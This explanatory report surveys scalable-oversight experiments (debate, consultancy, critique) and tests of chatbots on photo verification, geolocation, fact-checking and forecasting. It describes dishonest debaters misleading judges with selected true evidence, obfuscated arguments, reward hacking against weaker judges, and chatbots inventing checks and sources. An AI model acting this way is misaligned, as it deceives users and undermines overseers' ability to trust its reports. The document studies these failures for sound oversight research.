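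One exception is the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people made their own guess, then saw answers from AI systems and could switch. The teams got 81.7% of the answers right. People alone got little more than a third, and even always picking the right one of a team's AI systems for each question would have got only about three quarters. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, but people often used something an AI had supplied to revise their own answer, so a response could serve as a useful lead even when its conclusion was wrong.

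The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 questions and never told people whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers gave such feedback in any condition. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI did worse together than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it came from only 24 results and was too uncertain to rule out zero.

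Feedback would let people learn which of an AI's explanations to believe. But none of the 74 papers compared people who got feedback with otherwise similar people who didn't, so something else about those studies could explain their results. Someone who asks a chatbot about a photo usually gets no feedback unless they check the answer.

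## Experiments in which people judge AI systems that know more than they do

The crowd workers who rated a chatbot's sentences could have checked most of them alone, given enough time. Scalable oversight deals with cases where the judge can't redo the AI's work. For example, someone with no training in mathematics may have to decide whether an AI's thousand-page proof contains a mistake. To avoid taking the AI's word for it, they need a way to turn its knowledge into material they can check.

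Researchers have mainly tested consultancy, debate and critique. In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In *critique*, one AI gives an answer, and the same AI or another writes down what is wrong with it. Judges usually rely partly on material they can check and partly on trust in what the AI says, in proportions that vary between experiments.

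### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. In one example, two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can then decide the debate by settling the passport question, without seeing every argument for and against the two places.

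A question with an exact answer, such as how many prime numbers there are below a million, shows more clearly how this works:

1. Alice states the total, and also how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range.
2. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the part he disputes.
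4. After about twenty rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

The judge has done some simple arithmetic and tested one number, without counting any primes. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone.

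Real debaters and judges make mistakes, so the proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it using pictures instead of arguments and software instead of people. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, two programs that saw the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

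Part of that improvement came from an easier task, since the judge chose between two digits in the debates but among all ten with random pixels. A harder version gives a fairer comparison, because the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest program won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, still better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

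The programs could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. They could reveal only pixels that contained ink, which helped the liar. An honest debater could have disproved a false claim of 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it, and many of the successful lies were 8s and 9s. Irving and colleagues stress that the judge must be able to trust whatever the debaters reveal. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the judge the coin.

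### Quotations from a story the judge can't read

To test debate with human judges, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer and the judge can't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the story, about 28,000 characters long, but the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help.

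The debaters were also people, standing in for more capable AI systems. Most of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they were exact. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. In consultancy, one person argued for a randomly chosen answer and had twice as much space per turn.

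Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. Yet the debates were shorter (2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0) and quoted less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to believe a consultant's claim without a quotation, while a debater's claim becomes more believable if the opponent can't refute it. The judge of a debate therefore relies on the debaters' words as well as the quotations, but each debater has an opponent with the knowledge and motive to attack those words.

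Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, even though every highlighted quotation was genuine. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is the danger of omission described earlier, except that here the deceivers were human. In debates, the opponent could quote the missing passage. When judges got debates wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence (46%). In 25% of those debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

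When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

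In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of its argument for each turn, and a separate step picked the most persuasive. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

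| Who argued | Who judged | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the whole story get about 89% of such questions right, so Khan's human judges did about as well from short debates as they might have done by reading. On the 65% of questions where the judges were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. With AI judges, judgements became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, whereas a dishonest consultant faced no honest opponent whose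 skill could offset its own.

Khan and colleagues think their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Even with verified quotations, the judge's errors were most often due to a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because that debater had picked poor quotations.

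Earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from debates of only one or two turns, and the Google DeepMind study described in the previous section found none from a one-round exchange. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to longer debates, to letting the judge ask questions, and to not letting the judge read any of the story. Later evidence favours the last explanation. Khan's human judges were no more accurate when they could take part in the debate, and AI judges in a Google DeepMind experiment did about as well after one round as after three.

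### When the consultant must defend the wrong answer

In these experiments, the researchers tell the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time, so this rule alone may make consultancy look bad. The researchers chose the rule as a worst case, since an AI trained with rewards for convincing answers might learn to be convincing whether or not it is right. But ordinary chatbots don't choose their answers at random. If a consultant chose its own answer and was right 88% of the time, a judge who always believed it would be as accurate as Khan's human judges were with debate.

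In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested designs that meet this objection. In *open consultancy*, which they took from the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. In *open debate*, one debater does the same and an opponent has to argue for the other answer. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, which included mathematics, logic, science, and questions about images and hidden texts. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

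In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they agreed with the first debater somewhat less often when it was right, but were much better at noticing when it was wrong. So debate still has an advantage when the AI chooses which answer to defend.

Whether debate improves the judge's overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. On questions without images or a hidden text, the AI chose correctly 84% of the time, so for a net gain, debate had to raise accuracy on its wrong answers by more than about five times as much as it lowered accuracy on its right ones. On questions with images, where the AI was right 71% of the time, a ratio of about two and a half was enough. Open debate gave no overall gain in accuracy over open consultancy, and on hidden texts, where the AI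 was right 88% of the time, it did worse. It could still be the better choice where approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with having the judge answer unaided. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But every judge did better with the text itself than with a debate about it, which suggests that people should read the source themselves whenever they can. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate helped little or not at all. This fits the view that much of debate's success in the story experiments came from supplying missing facts, and that debate is worse at making up for weaker reasoning.

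### Critiques that the judge checks

Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by AI models help people find flaws in summaries and computer code, even without a full debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of this work that the critics sometimes describe problems that don't exist. A critique is therefore best treated as a claim to check. For example, a reader told that "this program fails when the list is empty" can run it with an empty list. In the 2022 work, larger models were better critics, but they also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

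In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide if a stronger AI's answer deserves a reward. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with answers that software could check. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a critic responded and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the task, the answer and the arguments. The comparison condition had no critic. It was open consultancy, because the proposer still chose its own answer.

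They scored judges by *macro-F1*. For correct answers, this measure combines the share that the judge identified with the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right. It does the same for wrong answers, then averages the two results. A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns of the table cover only cases the judge decided correctly, and show how often it worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what it had read.

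| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
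| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of incorrect answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairs was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic to quote. Because these two differences appeared together, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But the drop in checking resembles what happened to people who saw an AI's conclusion next to its evidence.

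Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough to judge a single answer.

Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded by a judge gradually learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model trained on mathematics with rewards from a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic in a debate, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. However, the critic may also learn to fool the judge unless the researchers limit what it can do. The experiment used only AI judges, so it doesn't show how long a person would stay accurate against a model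 that was learning to exploit their mistakes.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Another approach, called *factored evaluation*, is to divide an argument into steps and give each step to a different person, who needs to understand only that one. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step. The judges could spot some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

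Combining the judgements is difficult. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each checked by a different judge who is right 90% of the time. An average of two judges will object if the argument is sound, and 2.8 if one step is wrong, so somebody who sees three objections can't tell much from the number alone. Rejecting every argument with an objection would reject about 88% of the sound ones, while ignoring one or two objections would often mean ignoring the one that mattered. Sending the disputed steps to more judges would help only if the judges' mistakes are unrelated, and most judges may get the same step wrong if it is confusing.

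Debate avoids some of this because the opponent picks the step to examine, but the opponent has to know which step is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a way this can fail, the *obfuscated arguments* problem. A dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument for a false conclusion, and the honest debater can't give a simple rebuttal, even if they know the conclusion is false. This can't happen in the prime number example as long as Bob can count the primes in each half. Many real arguments have no such test, and an argument can be wrong without anyone being able to say where.

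### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges of the science fiction stories had no opinion about the answer beforehand, but people outside experiments often do. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, October 2026).

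The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D printing of organs. One pair was about American policy in the 1970s. In the true statement, the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. The false statement is more plausible to someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They first asked participants about such general beliefs, and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs.

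Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The researchers told participants not to consult any outside source. Unlike in the story experiments, there was no hidden text that software could check quotations against. A debater could give the date of Concorde's first commercial flight, but the participant had only that claim and the opponent's reaction to judge it by.

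| What participants did | Number of people | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In the debate group, 19 people changed from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 changed the other way. Carro and colleagues calculated a 2.8% chance of a result this lopsided if debate had no effect, after correcting for the number of tests they ran. Most of the gain came from people with a false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. In the consultancy group, 16 people changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

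This is good evidence that the debates changed more wrong answers than right ones, but weaker evidence that people ended up good at the task. Participants started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because of how the researchers selected them and wrote the false statements. A debate that only made people unsure could have moved them part of the way back to 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing in a group of 92, and the difference from the consultancy group's 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

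Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result for the third group gives no real evidence of this, since its p-value is 1.0 after correction. They argue that the third group finished about as accurate as the first, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment could have failed to detect a loss of most of the benefit.

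Combining people's answers seems to have helped. The researchers afterwards grouped participants who had read the same debate into threes and gave more weight to the more confident ones. The groups' verdicts were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% after. Discussing the debate with each other added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

The AI judges as a whole showed no similar improvement, but their results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Three other large models showed no clear change, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4b dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs, debate clearly helped two of five large models. Most of the AI judges already knew many of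 the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate compared with the people, who knew less.

### Steering a judge with true evidence

A judge who sees only true statements and draws their own conclusion can still be misled, because somebody else chooses what they see. Michael's dishonest consultants led people to wrong answers using genuine quotations. The obvious remedy is to add an opponent, who can supply whatever the other side left out. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that this protects the verdict but not everything else the judge takes away from the debate.

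In their example, two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater arguing this wins with accurate evidence. But there may be many accurate ways to make the case, and the debater picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which nobody has debated. The opponent has little reason to object, because the evidence is all true and the dispute is about safety.

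Holland and colleagues study this in a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the opponent may challenge any report too far from the truth. Because estimates are never exact, the rules have to tolerate small errors, so a debater can tilt every report slightly in the same direction without much reducing its chance of winning. Each tilt reveals almost nothing, but over many rounds they can add up to a strong hint about something the debate was not supposed to settle. This can happen even when every report is accurate enough and the conclusion is right.

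The model measures how much information the debate carries, not what a person would come to believe, and Holland and colleagues didn't test it on people. A hint may also be true. If the bridge really did suffer from neglect, the judge has learned something. Selection does harm when it favours one explanation over others that the evidence would support equally well, and a judge who sees only the selected evidence can't tell whether this has happened.

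The same problem arises when the AI supplies only evidence, because it still chooses the quotations. Its choices did no harm in the Google DeepMind experiment, but that AI wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias across many reports, as well as a large error in a single report. In their model, this catches much smaller biases but gives the judge more work. It works because each reported probability can be compared with a true value. But there is usually no agreed neutral selection of quotations or photographs, so an opponent who suspects bias would have to show the judge a different selection.

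## Tests of AI verdicts against known answers

The figures from Si's and Jain's experiments suggest that accepting an AI's verdict is the most accurate choice when the AI is right more than about three quarters of the time. To find out whether a system is that accurate on a particular kind of question, testers need questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. Journalists and researchers have run such tests on news photos, holiday photos, viral claims, hurricanes and world events, with very different results. Because chatbots keep changing, as Magnus pointed out, a score from 2025 may not hold for the models in use in late 2026.

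### Ten news photos

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes an August 2025 test of seven chatbots, including two versions of ChatGPT, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave the chatbots ten pictures of news events by agency photojournalists and asked whether each one was real, who took it, where and when. News sites had published the photos, so a fact-checker could answer fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Across 280 queries, the chatbots got the place, date and photographer all right 14 times, or 5% of the time.

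The newest model, GPT-5, answered correctly just over a quarter of the time. If each model got an equal share of the queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six models together gave about 3.

One of the pictures resembles the neighbour's flood photo. Alberto Saiz took it for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024, and it shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity searched for a matching flood using a number plate that looked Spanish, stucco walls with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. It found the Valencia disaster and its date, then searched for photographers who had covered it until it found Saiz. This was the only one of the ten photos that Perplexity got right.

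Grok picked up many of the same clues, but it also gave a lot of weight to a T-shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, then chose Italy because the other clues suggested Europe, and concluded that the photo showed floods there in Venice. Venice does flood, so the conclusion alone would have given a user no reason for suspicion, but a user who read the reasoning could have caught the mistake in seconds, because people wear T-shirts from places they don't live in.

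Ordinary reverse image search turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched the web for those words, which can fit many pictures. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco for one wrecked by shelling in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. Once a chatbot had the wrong place, it often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

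All ten photos were genuine, but every model called at least one of them AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza as fake, partly because its "thorough reverse search" had missed the picture in reputable outlets. The test doesn't show how well chatbots detect fakes, because the researchers included none, and a program that always answered "real" would have made no mistakes on this question.

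Microsoft's Copilot produced false reports of checks. For a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, its answer listed as supposed checks a reading of the file's camera data, three reverse image searches, a model of the sun's position and a search of US copyright records. The file was a screenshot and had no camera data. The answer named "John Smith" as the photographer and Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow as the location. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, had seen the same behaviour in 2023. In its *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?*, Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave a camera model and exposure settings for a photo without any such data, and linked to a Flickr album that doesn't exist. Users can't tell an invented list of checks from a real one by reading it, so they have to open the results or repeat at least one check.

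### Holiday photos and street scenes

Chatbots are better at geolocation, which means working out where a photo was taken, than at establishing a photo's provenance as a whole, of which geolocation is only one part. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 trials, testing 20 models on 25 of its own staff's travel photos, and compared them with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse.

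Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models and reported the results in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. It scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for an accurate and specific place such as a neighbourhood or a trail. Google's AI Mode came first and was the only model to identify the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Many of the older models had named Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while the two strongest versions of GPT-5 named a beach in France. For a photo of a city street, o4-mini-high had named the right street, but GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode named the wrong country.

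In the same month, the Tow Center found GPT-5 better than o4-mini-high and Bellingcat found it considerably worse, probably because the tasks differed. News sites had published the Tow Center's photos, and GPT-5 seemed at times to run a real reverse image search, which o4-mini-high did not. Bellingcat's holiday photos probably had no copies online, so the models had to recognise the place. Choosing between the two models for one task by their scores on the other would have meant picking the worse one. Bellingcat's readers could not act on its first result for long, because OpenAI removed the option to select o4-mini-high when it released GPT-5.

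How accurately AI locates a photo depends as much on the kind of photo as on the model. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of social-media-style photos within one kilometre of the correct location. About 85% of those photos contained some text, such as a shop sign. GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of street scenes from around the world within 100 kilometres.

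*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a Georgia Tech study, compared both the answers and the reasons of AI models with those of top human players. It used 500 scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View image. Three experts, including the reigning world champion Radu Casapu, wrote down the clues that led them to each answer. A language model then scored, from 0 to 100, how closely the AI models' clues matched the experts'. The experts scored only about 57 against each other, because there is often more than one good reason for the same answer.

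| Who answered | Right country | Match with an expert's clues |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts | 90.0% to 97.3% | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| A language model that knew the place but had no picture | Not applicable | 18.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country slightly more often than the weakest of the three experts, but less often than Casapu. Naming the right country and giving good clues were separate skills. GPT-4.1 gave the best clues of any model but got the country wrong more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' clues fell short of the experts' mostly because they left things out. Gemini 3 Pro's clues matched an expert's almost as well as another expert's did (52 compared with 55), but they covered far less of what the expert had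 noticed (38 compared with 65). Models tended to overlook small details, such as snow poles far down a road in Norway.

Some of the clues were also false. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine, but cited a Google Maps search it had no means of running. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that the models recognise a place in some way they don't report and then look for evidence to support it. In Georgia Tech's article on the project, Hays asks why invented details are so often consistent with a correct guess. If he is right, a user who finds a false reason has learned less about the verdict than they might think.

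### Why a poor judge can supply good clues

To establish a photo's provenance, a chatbot usually has to get several steps right. If there are four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of being right, the chatbot will get all four right 13% of the time. But it will get at least one right 97% of the time, which gives a person who treats the findings as leads, and can recognise a correct one, somewhere to start. Real mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong step often causes the next, so the gap between these figures will usually be smaller. It still helps explain how the same system can fail nearly every question about provenance and be useful to an investigator.

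For example, "Scheveningen" was the wrong verdict for Noordwijk but a useful lead, because it pointed to the right country and drew attention to the Ferris wheel. An investigator who looked up Scheveningen would see that its wheel stands on a pier, not among dunes, and could go on to check other Dutch beaches. The answer "France" would have delayed them more.

Chatbots also pick out details that people miss. Most of those in the Tow Center's test read the out-of-focus signs in a photo of a Los Angeles protest and used them to identify the exact spot. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told Columbia Journalism Review that chatbots help with details "that I might not immediately catch on to", such as plants, building styles and languages. This help is most valuable when a picture is newly posted and has no older copies to find. Caulfield agrees that a chatbot's value is in giving people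 clues to verify, but warns that people without some expertise can't tell when it is making things up. A chatbot can also present a bad clue as a good one, as Grok did with the T-shirt.

### Claims that fact-checkers were about to debunk

People who ask a chatbot about a viral picture often do so within hours, before anyone has published a careful answer. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began testing chatbots in this situation. Just before it published a fact check, the reporter put a neutral question about the claim to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Full Fact asked again after publication to see whether the answers had improved.

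In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors. Most models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. ChatGPT described a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. Some errors had nothing to do with the original claim. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports, then added a false story about the King and cited fake news articles for it.

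Full Fact's list of errors has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and many entries name more than one model. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication: 23 from Grok, 28 from the three Gemini models and nine from ChatGPT. Full Fact doesn't state how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. It would be 12% if all five models were asked about 100 claims, and 4% if they were asked about 300. Either rate would apply only to claims that fact-checkers chose to investigate, which are probably harder than the average question.

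Many answers improved after publication. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right, and in several other cases Grok and a Gemini model gave the right answer by citing Full Fact's own articles. In those cases the chatbot was passing on a human verdict, and a user could follow the link to the evidence behind it. But two Gemini models still said that a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

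OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through an API, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. OpenAI said this isn't the typical experience of a ChatGPT user, and also objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google said its models in the test were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them again. X, where users can ask Grok questions, did not reply.

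These objections are reasonable, especially the one about links, since a model that can't open a post may have to guess what it shows. But Google ran its own test only after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were presumably already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier. Full Fact counters that nobody outside the companies can tell which version of a model people are using in an app. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also gave seven of the 60 wrong answers.

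Chatbots did better in another test from the same month. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Timing may explain part of the difference from Full Fact's results, because a chatbot with web search can find a debunking of a known propaganda story but not of a picture from that morning.

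Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, and published its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Full Fact followed five leading models for ten weeks and found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, an article that an AI drafted and an editor checked.

### Hurricane tracks

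As with GenCast, the evidence for a hurricane forecast has to come from how accurate earlier forecasts were. James Franklin, formerly of the US National Hurricane Center, compares the main models' forecasts with where each storm went. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives Franklin's results up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google DeepMind's model had smaller average track errors than any other publicly available model. It also beat the center's official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days.

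AI models had already beaten the official hurricane forecast at nearly every range in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a gain of up to one extra day of warning.

The official forecasters can consult these models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the center spent the 2025 season experimenting with the new AI tools, starting by thoroughly comparing their forecasts with what happened. Experts who can see DeepMind's track therefore still produce a less accurate one, much as the pairs in Vaccaro's meta-analyses did worse than the better partner alone.

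Part of the reason is that the center deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency. An AI forecast can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, which makes it hard for officials to plan an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smallest errors overall, but it jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure this, so the model with the lowest error may not give officials the best forecast to act on.

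Accuracy on one quantity also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, even for the same storm. DeepMind predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecast, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both. The European weather centre's AI model showed promise in predicting tracks in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from past climate. Its developers found that this was because the model tended to underestimate strong storms, and they introduced a correction in August 2026. They could do so because they had a forecast and a measurement for every storm.

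### Forecasting questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", estimate the probability of future events. One question was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. Metaculus then combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

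Forecasters score higher when they gave a higher probability to what happened. The scoring is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the winner typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the loser did, and a one-point lead means about 1% higher. The table combines the spring result with those in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
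|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, since 99 questions leave a lot of uncertainty. In spring, the data were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots.

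Only a few carefully built systems achieved this record. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots instead of the best ten, their score fell to −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. The winner of the spring tournament ran several news searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts from different models, a much more elaborate process than typing a question into a chatbot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones.

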